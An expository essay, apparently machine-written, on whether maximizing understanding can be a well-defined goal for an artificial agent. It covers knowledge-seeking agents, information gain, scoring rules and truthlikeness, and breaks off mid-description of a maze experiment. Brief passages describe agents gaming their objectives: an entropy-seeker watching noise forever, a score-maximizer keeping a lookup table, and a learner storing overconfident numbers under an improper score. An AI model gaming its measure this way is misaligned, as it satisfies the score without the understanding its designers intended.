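# Can maximizing understanding be a well-defined goal for an artificial agent?

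## What would make "maximize understanding" a well-defined goal?

Computer scientists usually describe an artificial agent by the quantity it acts to maximize. A chess program might maximize games won. Most agents in the theory of reinforcement learning maximize a reward, a number they receive from outside after each action. Some theorists, and at least one AI company, have proposed agents that instead maximize how much they know about the world or how well they understand it. Decision theory, epistemology (the study of knowledge) and the theory of what computers can compute all bear on whether anyone can state such a goal exactly enough for a machine to pick whichever of two courses of action yields more understanding.

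Since 2011 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau and several colleagues have studied "knowledge-seeking agents", mathematical idealizations that explore any world a computer could simulate. Orseau explained the idea informally in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In July 2023 Elon Musk announced xAI, a company whose mission is to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*).

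### An agent in a room with two levers

An agent might be in a closed room with two levers and a lamp. At each step it pulls one lever (an action) and the lamp flashes green or red (an observation). The sequence of actions and observations so far is the agent's history. After two steps, the history might be "left, green, right, red". A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history. "Always pull left" is a policy, and so is "pull left until the lamp flashes red, then pull right forever". *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys a family of agents built on this model. The model is attractive because it assumes very little. The agent need not see everything that matters in its surroundings, and some of its mistakes may be permanent.

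The agent does not know how the levers work, so it considers hypotheses, each describing how the room responds to its actions. Suppose it has two hypotheses, A and B, and under both the right lever gives green half the time, at random. The left lever gives green 80% of the time under A and 20% under B. The agent's prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before its first pull, here one half. It then pulls the left lever and sees green. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of green under that hypothesis, then divides by the agent's overall probability of green, which is 0.5. The resulting probabilities, called the posterior, are 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If the agent had pulled the right lever instead, its posterior would have equalled its prior, because that lever is equally likely to give green under A and B.

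Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. An even split between two hypotheses has an entropy of 1 bit, and an 80-20 split has 0.72 bits. The pull of the left lever therefore removed 0.28 bits of uncertainty, which is its information gain.

A realistic agent would need far more than two hypotheses. Theorists often consider every world that some computer program could generate and weight them by a universal prior, which gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. A world whose shortest program is *n* bits long usually gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is called the world's Kolmogorov complexity.

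The goal can be defined by a utility function, a rule that gives every history a number. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses numbers from 0 to 1. Many papers give the agent a number at every step and add them up, with later steps counting for less, which also gives each history a number. One possible utility function for the lever room is the total information gained since the start. This is a function of the history even though it concerns the agent's beliefs, because the prior and Bayes' rule fix what the agent believes after every history. An agent that began with a different prior would get a different number from the same pulls and flashes. *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to software for such agents, therefore describes knowledge as an objective quantity only up to the choice of hypotheses and prior.

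The agent cannot choose its history, since the lamp has a say in it. It can only choose a policy, and it ranks policies by expected value: the average utility of the histories that might follow, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, for a policy π and utility function *u*,

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\,u(h).$$

With two pulls and information gain as its utility, an agent pulls left both times. Two left pulls have a 68% chance of producing two flashes of the same color, which would cut the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.32, a gain of about 0.68 bits. They have a 32% chance of producing one flash of each color, which would leave the agent as uncertain as it began. The expected gain is therefore 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0, or about 0.46 bits, compared with 0.28 bits for one left pull and one right pull and zero for two right pulls.

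### True belief, knowledge and understanding

Proposals for such agents use the words "truth", "knowledge" and "understanding" almost interchangeably, but philosophers distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* begins with a case from Plato's *Meno* in which a traveler with a merely true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as surely as one who knows the way. Plato's explanation of why knowledge is still better is that it is tethered to the truth. If the road seems at first to run in the wrong direction, the traveler who knows the way will keep walking, while the one who guessed right may turn back. Most later accounts of knowledge also add something to true belief, such as good reasons or a reliable method, that keeps the belief from being right by accident.

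A person can know that it is raining and know almost nothing else about rain, but understanding something means seeing "how things hang together", in a phrase from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause, but the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that a curious person would keep asking until they saw how the cause produces the effect. On several accounts, understanding is distinguished by the ability to say what would change if something else did. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one they have never seen.

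If an agent in the lever room correctly guesses that the left lever mostly gives green, it has a true belief. After a hundred pulls, it has knowledge. To understand the lever, it would have to grasp why green is common, perhaps because a contact under the handle is worn, and predict what the lever would do with a new contact.

The choice among the three matters a good deal if a machine will maximize the one chosen. An agent that counted its true beliefs could do very well by memorizing telephone directories, but hardly anyone wants to know the 589th name in the 1971 Dallas phone book (the encyclopedia's example). *Understanding* (Grimm 2009) reports that many philosophers of science think inquiry aims at more than true beliefs. It may even aim at something that is not wholly true. Catherine Elgin points out that the ideal gas law improved people's understanding of gases although no actual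 gas obeys it. Other philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, hold that understanding requires mostly true beliefs.

Kvanvig also argues that understanding comes in degrees and knowledge does not. If he is right, understanding is a better candidate for maximization than knowledge. But degrees don't by themselves provide a numerical measure. If one person understands tides and another understands engines, the ordinary notion of understanding doesn't determine which of them understands more.

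### Final and instrumental goals

People mostly want knowledge for what they can do with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of true beliefs about local geography, which help people get to work on time, and adds that people may also care about such things for their own sakes. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else.

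Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, an intelligent machine could have understanding as its final goal, but need not. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Learning how their surroundings work is plausibly one of these, so an agent may investigate its world diligently without valuing understanding for its own sake.

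Suppose the agent in the lever room earns a coin for every green flash and wants only coins. It will test the left lever, because what it learns can help it earn more coins. Once the evidence makes hypothesis B probable enough, it will switch to the right lever for good and learn nothing more. If the evidence favors A, it will keep pulling the left lever long after there is nothing left to learn. An agent whose final goal is information would ignore the coins and pull the left lever in both cases for as long as doubt remained. A standing problem in reinforcement learning is how to divide effort between exploring and using what the agent already knows to get reward. Orseau observes in the MIRI interview that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have this problem, because it achieves its goal by exploring.

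### Four conditions

A goal of this kind is well defined, in the sense that matters for building or analyzing an agent, if it meets four conditions:

1. Every history gets a number.
2. Some policy attains the best expected value or comes arbitrarily close to it.
3. A computer can approximate that policy.
4. A higher number means more understanding.

A goal can fail any one of these while nothing is wrong with it on the other three counts.

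A goal is not well defined if it leaves some outcomes without a value. For example, an agent's score might be its mark in an examination on the levers after a thousand pulls, with an examiner so good that a better mark always reflects better understanding. If the power fails at pull 600, the agent gets no mark. A computer could find the best policy among those certain to reach the examination, but a policy that risks a power failure has no expected value. The same problem arises in the general theory. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that some hypotheses under a universal prior predict the beginning of a history and then nothing further, and that no algorithm can filter them out. The missing predictions can be interpreted as a chance that the agent dies, in which case the truncated history is given its own utility. They can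 also be interpreted as ignorance of what comes next, in which case the agent, in the version Wyeth and Hutter examine, assumes the worst continuation. The concept of understanding favors neither interpretation, so the agent's designer has to choose one.

Condition 2 does not require a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward once, at a step *t* of its choosing, and receives 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one step longer is always better, so no policy is best, but an agent that waits long enough can get as close to 1 as anyone likes, which is enough to meet the condition.

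The serious failure comes from scores with no upper limit. Suppose the agent earns a point for each fact it comes to understand, and the library behind the left lever holds 2 facts with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds one point to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If the right lever leads to a library twice the size, its expected value is infinite too, and the agent has no grounds for preferring it, even though every possible history has a finite score. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) proves that the problem is general. If a computable utility function of the agent's observations has no upper limit, and the prior resembles the universal one, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, because some simple programs always yield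 utilities that grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

De Blanc notes that the simplest remedy is to bound the utility function. Expected utility then has a least upper bound, and some policies come as close to it as we like. To ensure that a best policy exists, Wyeth and Hutter also require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events matter less and less the further in the future they are. The drawback of bounding a score for understanding is that, past some point, even a very large advance can add almost nothing to it.

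In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) say that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable. A program for such an agent produces a series of answers that converge on the right one. We can stop it at any time and take its latest answer, but we can never be sure that answer is final. They call a policy near-optimal if, after every history, its value is within a small margin of the best possible value.

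The following goal fails this test. An agent sees one sentence of arithmetic, which may be any of infinitely many, and answers "true" or "false". It scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Assume that a correct answer shows some understanding of the sentence. Every history then has a score, and the best policy is to answer correctly every time. But a near-optimal policy would have to get every sentence right, and logicians have proved that no program converges on the truth of all of them, even if it can revise its answers forever.

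The quantity an agent maximizes must also measure understanding. An entropy-seeking agent gets more utility from less probable observations. In the lever room, pulling the right lever always gives it 1 bit, because green and red stay equally likely whatever it learns. The left lever gives 1 bit on the first pull and about 0.90 on average on the second, when the agent considers the color it saw before more likely. Pulling the right lever forever is therefore an optimal policy, but it teaches the agent nothing. The mathematics is sound, and Leike and Hutter proved that near-optimal entropy-seeking policies are limit computable for agents with a finite lifetime, but this utility doesn't measure understanding. Orseau acknowledges the same problem with his 2011 agent, which might watch the static on a badly tuned television forever.

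Everyone agrees that an agent learns nothing from noise, but Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, describe a harder case. They imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations, and EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance. On a test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in performance will rank LOOK-UP higher, while someone who thinks that it consists in what a system has inside will prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues leave the ranking open. Their framework allows for several senses of understanding, and a system can have one without another, so they ask researchers to specify which one they mean. The designer of a maximizing agent has to make that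 choice in advance, because an agent built to raise its test score would discard the equation and keep the table.

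## Can truth itself be scored?

A designer who doesn't want to choose among senses of understanding might settle for truth. Philosophers disagree about what understanding adds to true belief, but few would call someone with mostly false beliefs well informed. The simplest such goal is to hold as many true beliefs as possible.

### Counting truths

Suppose the agent in the lever room sees the lamp flash green and believes "the first flash was green". It can then infer "the first flash was green or Napoleon died in Peru", and it can form endless further beliefs by replacing the claim about Napoleon with any other claim. All of these beliefs are true, because "p or q" is true whenever p is true. If every true belief earns a point, the agent can earn unlimited points this way and has no reason to pull a lever again.

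If the designer counts only the true statements that the agent has stored, the agent would fill its memory with them. If the designer counts everything that follows from the agent's beliefs, one true belief is worth infinitely many points, so every agent with a true belief gets the same score. Counting what the agent still doesn't know is no better. In *The Measure of Knowledge* (2013), the philosopher Nick Treanor points out that if there are infinitely many truths, he is ignorant of just as many now as he was at ten.

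A rule against redundant "or" statements wouldn't fix the method, because the agent could still raise its score by memorizing telephone directories. Each phone number would count as much as the law of gravitation, and so would the distance between any two grains of sand in the Sahara, an example Treanor takes from Ernest Sosa.

Treanor imagines two people with extraordinary memories. Smith travels the world and learns everything in a 30-volume encyclopedia. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, repeatedly extending a tape measure and memorizing each reading. For every truth Smith learns, Jones learns at least one. Smith plainly knows more, but an agent that maximizes the number of truths it learns would have no reason to prefer Smith's life, and would choose Jones's if he learned truths faster.

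Many epistemologists conclude from such cases that inquiry aims at important truths and not just at truth. In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2012), Treanor thinks they mistakenly measure the amount of truth by counting sentences. "Affan has a daughter and a son" and "Affan has a daughter" are each one sentence, but the first contains more truth. A sentence about how stars form may likewise contain more truth than a sentence about two grains of sand. If so, preferring the sentence about stars doesn't show that we want something other than truth, just as preferring nuggets to dust doesn't show that miners want something other than gold.

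This reply defends truth as an aim, but an agent can't maximize an amount that nobody knows how to measure. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor rejects the idea of breaking every sentence down into the smallest truths it contains and counting those, because he sees no reason to think that ordinary language has such a bottom level. A pamphlet that describes a castle as sandstone does not contain the full truth about what sandstone is. He also stipulates that Jones matches Smith even in the number of smallest truths, if there are any.

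He himself proposes that people know more the more closely the world resembles their picture of it. He admits that nobody understands resemblance well, so the proposal reduces one problem to another. Habgood-Coote (2022), in *Knowing More (About Questions)*, goes back to counting, but counts complete answers to whichever question the context makes relevant. A designer could use that method, but only after deciding which question is relevant.

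### Scoring degrees of belief

Counting also leaves out confidence. After one green flash, the agent in the lever room gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.8, which is neither belief nor disbelief. Philosophers and statisticians grade such a probability with a penalty that grows with its distance from A's truth value, which is 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false.

The Brier penalty is the square of that distance. If the agent gives A a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 if A is true and 0.8² = 0.64 if A is false. The logarithmic penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. For the same probability of 0.8, using base 2, it is 0.32 bits if A is true and 2.32 bits if A is false. When an agent has opinions on several propositions, its total penalty is the sum of the individual penalties.

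Some penalties that look just as sensible have strange effects. *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* (Levinstein, 2018) describes an urn that contains a red, a green and a blue ball, from which someone will draw one at random. Suppose the penalty is the unsquared distance between each probability and the truth value, added up over the three colors. An agent that gives each color a probability of 1/3 incurs a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. An agent that gives each color a probability of 0 incurs only 1, although one of the three is bound to be drawn. Under the Brier penalty, the first agent incurs 2/3 and the second incurs 1.

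A score is strictly proper if an agent always expects the lowest penalty from the probabilities it actually has. Suppose its probability for A is *p* and it considers storing the number *x* instead. Its expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Only (*x* − *p*)² depends on *x*, and it is smallest when *x* = *p*, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The following table gives the penalty that an agent with a probability of 0.8 for A expects for each of several numbers it might store.

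| Number stored | Brier | Logarithmic (bits) | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |

Under the plain-distance penalty, the agent scores best by storing 1, a certainty it doesn't have. An agent that strictly follows Bayes' rule can't choose what to store, but a machine that learns to produce whatever numbers score best would end up overconfident.

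Requiring a score to be proper rules out bad scores but leaves many good ones, which can disagree about which agent is more accurate. Suppose one agent gives two true statements probabilities of 0.5 each, and another gives them 1 and 0.27. The first agent is more accurate by the Brier score (0.50 against 0.53, where lower is better), and the second by the logarithmic score (1.89 bits against 2, where lower is again better). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports some arguments that single out the Brier score and others that allow a whole family of proper scores. In one of the latter, Levinstein judges a probability by the practical decisions it leads to, which suggests that the right score depends on what the agent will have to decide.

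An accuracy score is also not yet a utility function, because the penalties above depend on whether A is true, which may be impossible to tell from the agent's history. The designer can instead use the penalty the agent expects given its beliefs. After one green flash, this is 0.16 on the Brier score and 0.72 bits on the logarithmic score, where it equals the entropy of the agent's beliefs. No substitute is needed if the question concerns something the agent will observe, such as the color of the next flash.

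### Which questions count

The Brier score doesn't determine which propositions the agent should have opinions on. If the goal is to minimize the total penalty, the best policy is to have no opinions, because each new one can only raise the total. If the goal is to minimize the average penalty, an agent can score perfectly by having only the opinion that the lamp is either green or not green. If the designer instead awards one point per opinion, minus the penalty, the agent earns a full point for every such tautology and can produce them forever, just as it could with "p or q".

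Jennifer Carr noticed that this problem resembles one in population ethics, where philosophers compare populations of different sizes to decide whether adding people makes the world better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew has since proved an impossibility result like the ones in that field. The designer can avoid the problem by fixing the list of propositions in advance. A short list is easy to score, but learning about anything outside it won't raise the agent's score.

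An agent that wants to understand the universe presumably needs an endless list of questions, but a total penalty over an endless list can fail to measure progress. Suppose the list contains infinitely many unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the agent gives "yes" a probability of one half on each. Every question adds 0.25 to its Brier penalty, so the total is infinite. If the agent then learns a million answers, the total is still infinite, so by this measure it has made no progress.

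The usual mathematical remedy is to weight the questions so that the sum stays finite. The first question might have weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights, however small, add up to infinity. Somebody therefore has to decide which questions matter more. If the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park comes first on the list and the fundamental theory of physics comes twentieth, the grass counts about 524,000 times as much as the physics. Levinstein notes that a weighted Brier score is proper for any fixed, positive weights, so checking that the score is proper won't show that this list puts the questions in the wrong order.

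Letting the agent discover for itself what matters can make a proper score improper, because the weights then depend on the facts. Levinstein argues that importance often does depend on the facts. Lyndon Johnson nearly lost his second bid for the US Senate, and if he had lost, five volumes about his life would not be worth knowing. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to Johnson having won and 0.5 to his campaign having been well funded. It is 80% confident that the two go together, so that he won if he had the money and lost if he didn't. The question about funding has weight 3 if he won and weight 1 if he lost. If the agent reports its honest probability of 0.5 for good funding, its expected weighted penalty is 0.50. If it stores 0.65 instead, the expected penalty falls to about 0.46, because the error grows only if the campaign was not well funded, in which case he probably lost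 and the weight is 1. A designer who wants to keep a simple weighted score proper therefore has to fix the weights before the agent has learned anything.

### Closeness to the truth

Even on a well-chosen list, an accuracy score may ignore how far a wrong answer is from the truth. The flag of Suriname has one star. One person is certain that it has two, while another gives two and three a probability of one half each. If the list consists of "one star", "two stars" and "three stars", the first person's Brier penalty is 2 and the second person's is 1.5. The philosopher Graham Oddie objects that the first person is closer to the truth, since two is closer to one than three is.

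A designer could reverse this ranking by adding the proposition "one or two stars" to the list and giving it a weight of 3. The first person is certain of it, and right, so their total stays at 2. The second person's total rises to 2.25. However, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that this approach can't succeed in general, because propriety conflicts with principles about closeness that all theorists of the subject accept. In *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, Schoenfield replies that a proper score can value closeness, and Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, also defends a combined approach. Whoever is right, the designer has to specify how close the answers are to one another, which is easy for numbers of stars but much harder for theories.

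Karl Popper made the first serious attempt at a general definition of closeness to the truth in the early 1960s. He expected nearly all scientific theories to be false and wanted to explain how replacing one false theory with another could still be progress. On his definition, theory A is at least as close to the truth as theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false ones that B lacks. A is closer if it also has a true consequence that B lacks or lacks a false one that B has.

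The definition works well for true theories. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, it ranks "hot and rainy" closer to the truth than "hot". But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the definition never ranks one false theory above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof in two steps. Let A be the forecast "cold, rainy and windy" and B the forecast "cold, dry and still".

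1. *Extra truths bring extra falsehoods.* A implies the truth "it is rainy", which B does not. A also implies a falsehood, "it is cold". It therefore implies "it is rainy and cold", which is false. B does not imply this, because B does not imply that it is rainy. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
2. *Removing falsehoods removes truths.* B implies the falsehood "it is still", which A does not. Consider the statement "if it is cold, it is still". Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true. B implies it, because B implies that it is still. If A implied it too, then A, which implies that it is cold, would imply that it is still, and it doesn't. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

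The same steps work for any two false theories, since every false theory has at least one false consequence that can replace "it is cold". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded that a precise definition wasn't necessary. Someone programming an agent to get closer to the truth needs one, even if a philosopher of science may not.

Popper was also tempted to compare theories by their true consequences alone. On that measure, a false theory gets closer to the truth whenever it claims more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes someone who believes that there are nine planets, when there are eight. This false belief would get closer to the truth if the person added that all nine are made of green cheese. An agent with this goal could raise any false theory's score by adding arbitrary claims to it.

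### Hot, rainy and windy

Tichý proposed instead to measure how closely the world a theory describes resembles the actual one. The weather example has three features and eight possible kinds of weather, and the simplest measure counts the features a forecast gets wrong. "Cold, rainy, windy" has one error, "cold, dry, windy" has two, and "cold, dry, still" has three. This seems obviously right, and unlike Popper's definition, it can rank false theories.

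Scoring theories by their distance from the truth requires a further rule for theories that allow more than one possibility. One such rule takes the average distance of those possibilities from the truth. Suppose one theory holds that the number of planets is 8, 19 or 20, and another that it is 8 or anything from 10 to 20. The actual number is 8, so both theories are true, and the first is more informative because it rules out more. But its possibilities are off by 7.7 planets on average, compared with 6.4 for the second, so the rule places the more informative theory further from the truth. Popper would have rejected that result, while others accept it. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner argue that there is no objective way to choose among the many possible rules.

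Miller found a deeper problem. Imagine people who have a word for "hot" but none for "rainy" or "windy". They call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. With these words they can describe any weather that we can. The actual weather is hot, rainy and windy, which they would describe as hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

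In their language, the forecast "cold, rainy, windy" is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan, because it predicts rain and wind without heat, so it is wrong on all three counts. "Cold, dry, still" is both Minnesotan and Arizonan, so its only error is the temperature.

| Forecast | Errors in our words | In the other words | Errors in the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
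| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The ranking has reversed, although neither the weather nor the forecasts have changed. Logic alone favors neither vocabulary. We could call "Minnesotan" an artificial compound of two simpler ideas, but the other people could say the same of our word "rainy", since it is equivalent to "hot if and only if Minnesotan". For a machine, the difference might be only a choice of which three bits to use to record the weather.

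Accuracy scores have the same problem, because choosing how much each proposition counts amounts to choosing a vocabulary. With our three words, we can express 256 different propositions about the weather, one for each set of the eight possibilities. If all 256 count equally, someone who is certain of any one of the three forecasts gets a Brier penalty of 128, so the forecasts tie. If only "hot", "rainy" and "windy" count, the penalties for the three forecasts are 1, 2 and 3 respectively. If only "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" count, they are 3, 2 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

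One reply is that only some words pick out real divisions in nature. Most people feel that rain is a genuine feature of the world and Minnesotan weather is not. Treanor's measure of knowledge needs a similar assumption, and he acknowledges that it depends on rebutting well-known objections to the idea of objective overall similarity. The philosopher David Armstrong would leave it to developed science to discover which properties are genuine. This is reasonable as metaphysics, but an agent can't guide its research by a score it can compute only once science is finished. It could instead assign probabilities to the candidate vocabularies, perhaps according to which properties seem to enter into causal relations, and average the resulting scores. The designer would then have to supply a prior over vocabularies as well as over hypotheses.

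Tichý and Oddie have suggested another reply, that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. On this view, how close a possibility is to its neighbors is part of what makes it that possibility, so the translations in the table are wrong and nothing has reversed. But physicists regard classical mechanics as the same theory whether they formulate it in terms of mass and position or mass and momentum. Also, if no translation between such vocabularies is ever exact, two agents that use different ones can each make progress by their own measure, with no common measure for comparing them.

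A third option is to judge closeness to the truth by someone's interests. Suppose a power grid relies on dams and wind turbines, and demand for electricity rises in hot weather. The grid's manager wants rain and wind when it is hot and can do without them when it is cold, so what matters to her is whether the weather is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan. She would find "cold, dry, still" a better forecast than "cold, rainy, windy", because it correctly implies that supply will match demand. A farmer with a field to water would disagree. This option gives a designer a usable score, but the designer has to give up the idea that one theory is closer to the truth than another regardless of who is asking. An instruction to get as close to the truth as possible would then be incomplete until someone specified whose interests count.

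## Can information gain serve as the goal?

An agent can calculate how much it has learned without knowing the truth, because information gain compares its current beliefs only with its earlier ones. The designer also seems not to need to list the questions that matter if the agent uses the universal prior, since that prior covers every world a computer could simulate.

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. He was responding to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximizes reward in any computable world. AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its rewards, so Orseau did not consider it fully autonomous. It can also settle for a poor policy because it explores too little. Orseau placed his agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences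 with a universal prior. Solomonoff induction only predicts. Orseau's agent also acts, as AIXI does, but to learn rather than to get reward.

The 2011 agent works well only in worlds without randomness. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the idea to worlds with random events, and its information-seeking agent is the most complete formal proposal of its kind. *QKSA* (2023) adapted it to quantum environments.

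### The universal prior and the mixture

Each of the agent's hypotheses ν (the Greek letter nu) is a computable world, possibly a random one, and gives a probability ν(*e*) to every observation *e* that might follow the agent's next action. The universal prior gives ν the weight

$$w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where *K*(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. A world whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits gets about one in a million. The weights add up to no more than 1 if no program is the beginning of another, which the designer can ensure by choosing a suitable programming language.

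To predict the next observation, the agent averages the predictions of all its hypotheses according to their weights. The result is called the mixture, ξ (xi):

$$\xi(e)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e).$$

This overall probability is the denominator in Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis ν by ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*), so a hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the observation a higher probability than the mixture did.

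### Looking for disagreement

Instead of the fall in entropy, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, measure information gain by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

$$\mathrm{IG}(e)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}.$$

Information gain can be measured as the reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, or as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones. The divergence is zero if an observation leaves the beliefs unchanged and positive otherwise. The two measures can give different results for a single observation. Suppose the agent gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.8 and hypothesis B a probability of 0.2, then pulls the left lever and sees red, which makes the two equally likely. Its entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, so it has lost 0.28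 bits by the first measure but gained 0.32 bits by the second. The second measure seems better if the agent's confidence in A was misplaced. But the two measures have the same average over the possible observations, so an agent that maximizes expected gain behaves the same way under either.

To find that average, the agent weights the gain from each observation by its probability ξ(*e*):

$$\sum_e \xi(e)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}.$$

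By Bayes' rule, ξ(*e*) × *w*(ν | *e*) equals *w*(ν) × ν(*e*), and the ratio inside the logarithm equals ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*). Substituting both gives

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_e \nu(e)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

KL(ν‖ξ) measures how far the predictions of one hypothesis, ν, diverge from those of the mixture, ξ. The expected information gain from an action is therefore the average of this divergence over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. An action has a high value if plausible hypotheses disagree about its result, and no value if they all make the same prediction. The formula also holds for a whole policy if *e* stands for a sequence of observations.

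### A lever and a coin

The entropy-seeking agent gets a utility of −log₂ ξ(*e*) from each observation, which on average is the entropy of the mixture's prediction. Writing *H* for entropy and splitting the logarithm in the last formula shows how the two goals are related:

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)=H(\xi)-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,H(\nu).$$

The last term is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. An entropy-seeking agent is rewarded for this noise, unlike an information-seeking agent.

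Suppose an agent can either press a lever that displays 0 or 1, or watch someone toss a coin it knows is fair. Under hypothesis A the lever always shows 1, and under hypothesis B it shows 1 half the time. The agent assigns each hypothesis a probability of one half, so the probability of a 1 under the mixture is 0.75. The divergence from the mixture is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits for A and 0.208 bits for B, and their average is 0.311 bits.

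Calculating the expected gain from the posteriors gives the same figure. With probability 1/4, the lever shows 0, which rules out A and removes the whole bit of uncertainty. With probability 3/4, it shows 1, which raises the probability of A to 2/3 and removes only 0.082 bits. The average is 0.311 bits.

| Action | Entropy of the observation | Noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
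| Press the lever | 0.811 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.311 bits |
| Watch the coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The information-seeking agent presses the lever, and the entropy-seeking agent watches the coin. They make these choices however far ahead they plan. No sequence of binary observations can have more entropy than a sequence of fair coin tosses, so watching the coin forever is optimal for the entropy-seeking agent. Pulling the right lever was optimal for it in the room with the lamp for the same reason.

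If the agent knows that its world contains no randomness, the noise term is zero and the two goals coincide. Even then, the entropy-seeking agent can prefer an uninformative action if the world might end. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions, where the world has ended if no observation comes. The first action has a 10% chance of producing an observation, which is 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other. The second has a 50% chance of producing a 0 under both hypotheses. Only the first action can distinguish the hypotheses, but its expected utility is 0.43 bits, compared with 0.5 for the second. They solve the problem by rescaling the probabilities of the observations so that they add up to 1. The expected utility is then 1 bit for the first action and 0 for the second.

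### Mazes with a little or a lot to learn

Total information gain, measured as a fall in entropy, is the agent's entropy at the start minus its entropy at the end. Entropy is never negative, so the agent can't gain more than the entropy of its prior. If it is looking for an object that is equally likely to be in any of 100 places, it can gain at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits.

Aslanides and colleagues tested such an agent in 2017 in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 tiles, which are tiny by the standards of later AI research. One tile in each maze held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time, but it looked like any empty tile. The agent could see only which of the four neighboring tiles were walls. Considering every future exactly would have taken too long, so the agent planned six steps ahead and estimated the value of its options from 600 simulated futures. The researchers averaged the results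 over 50 runs.

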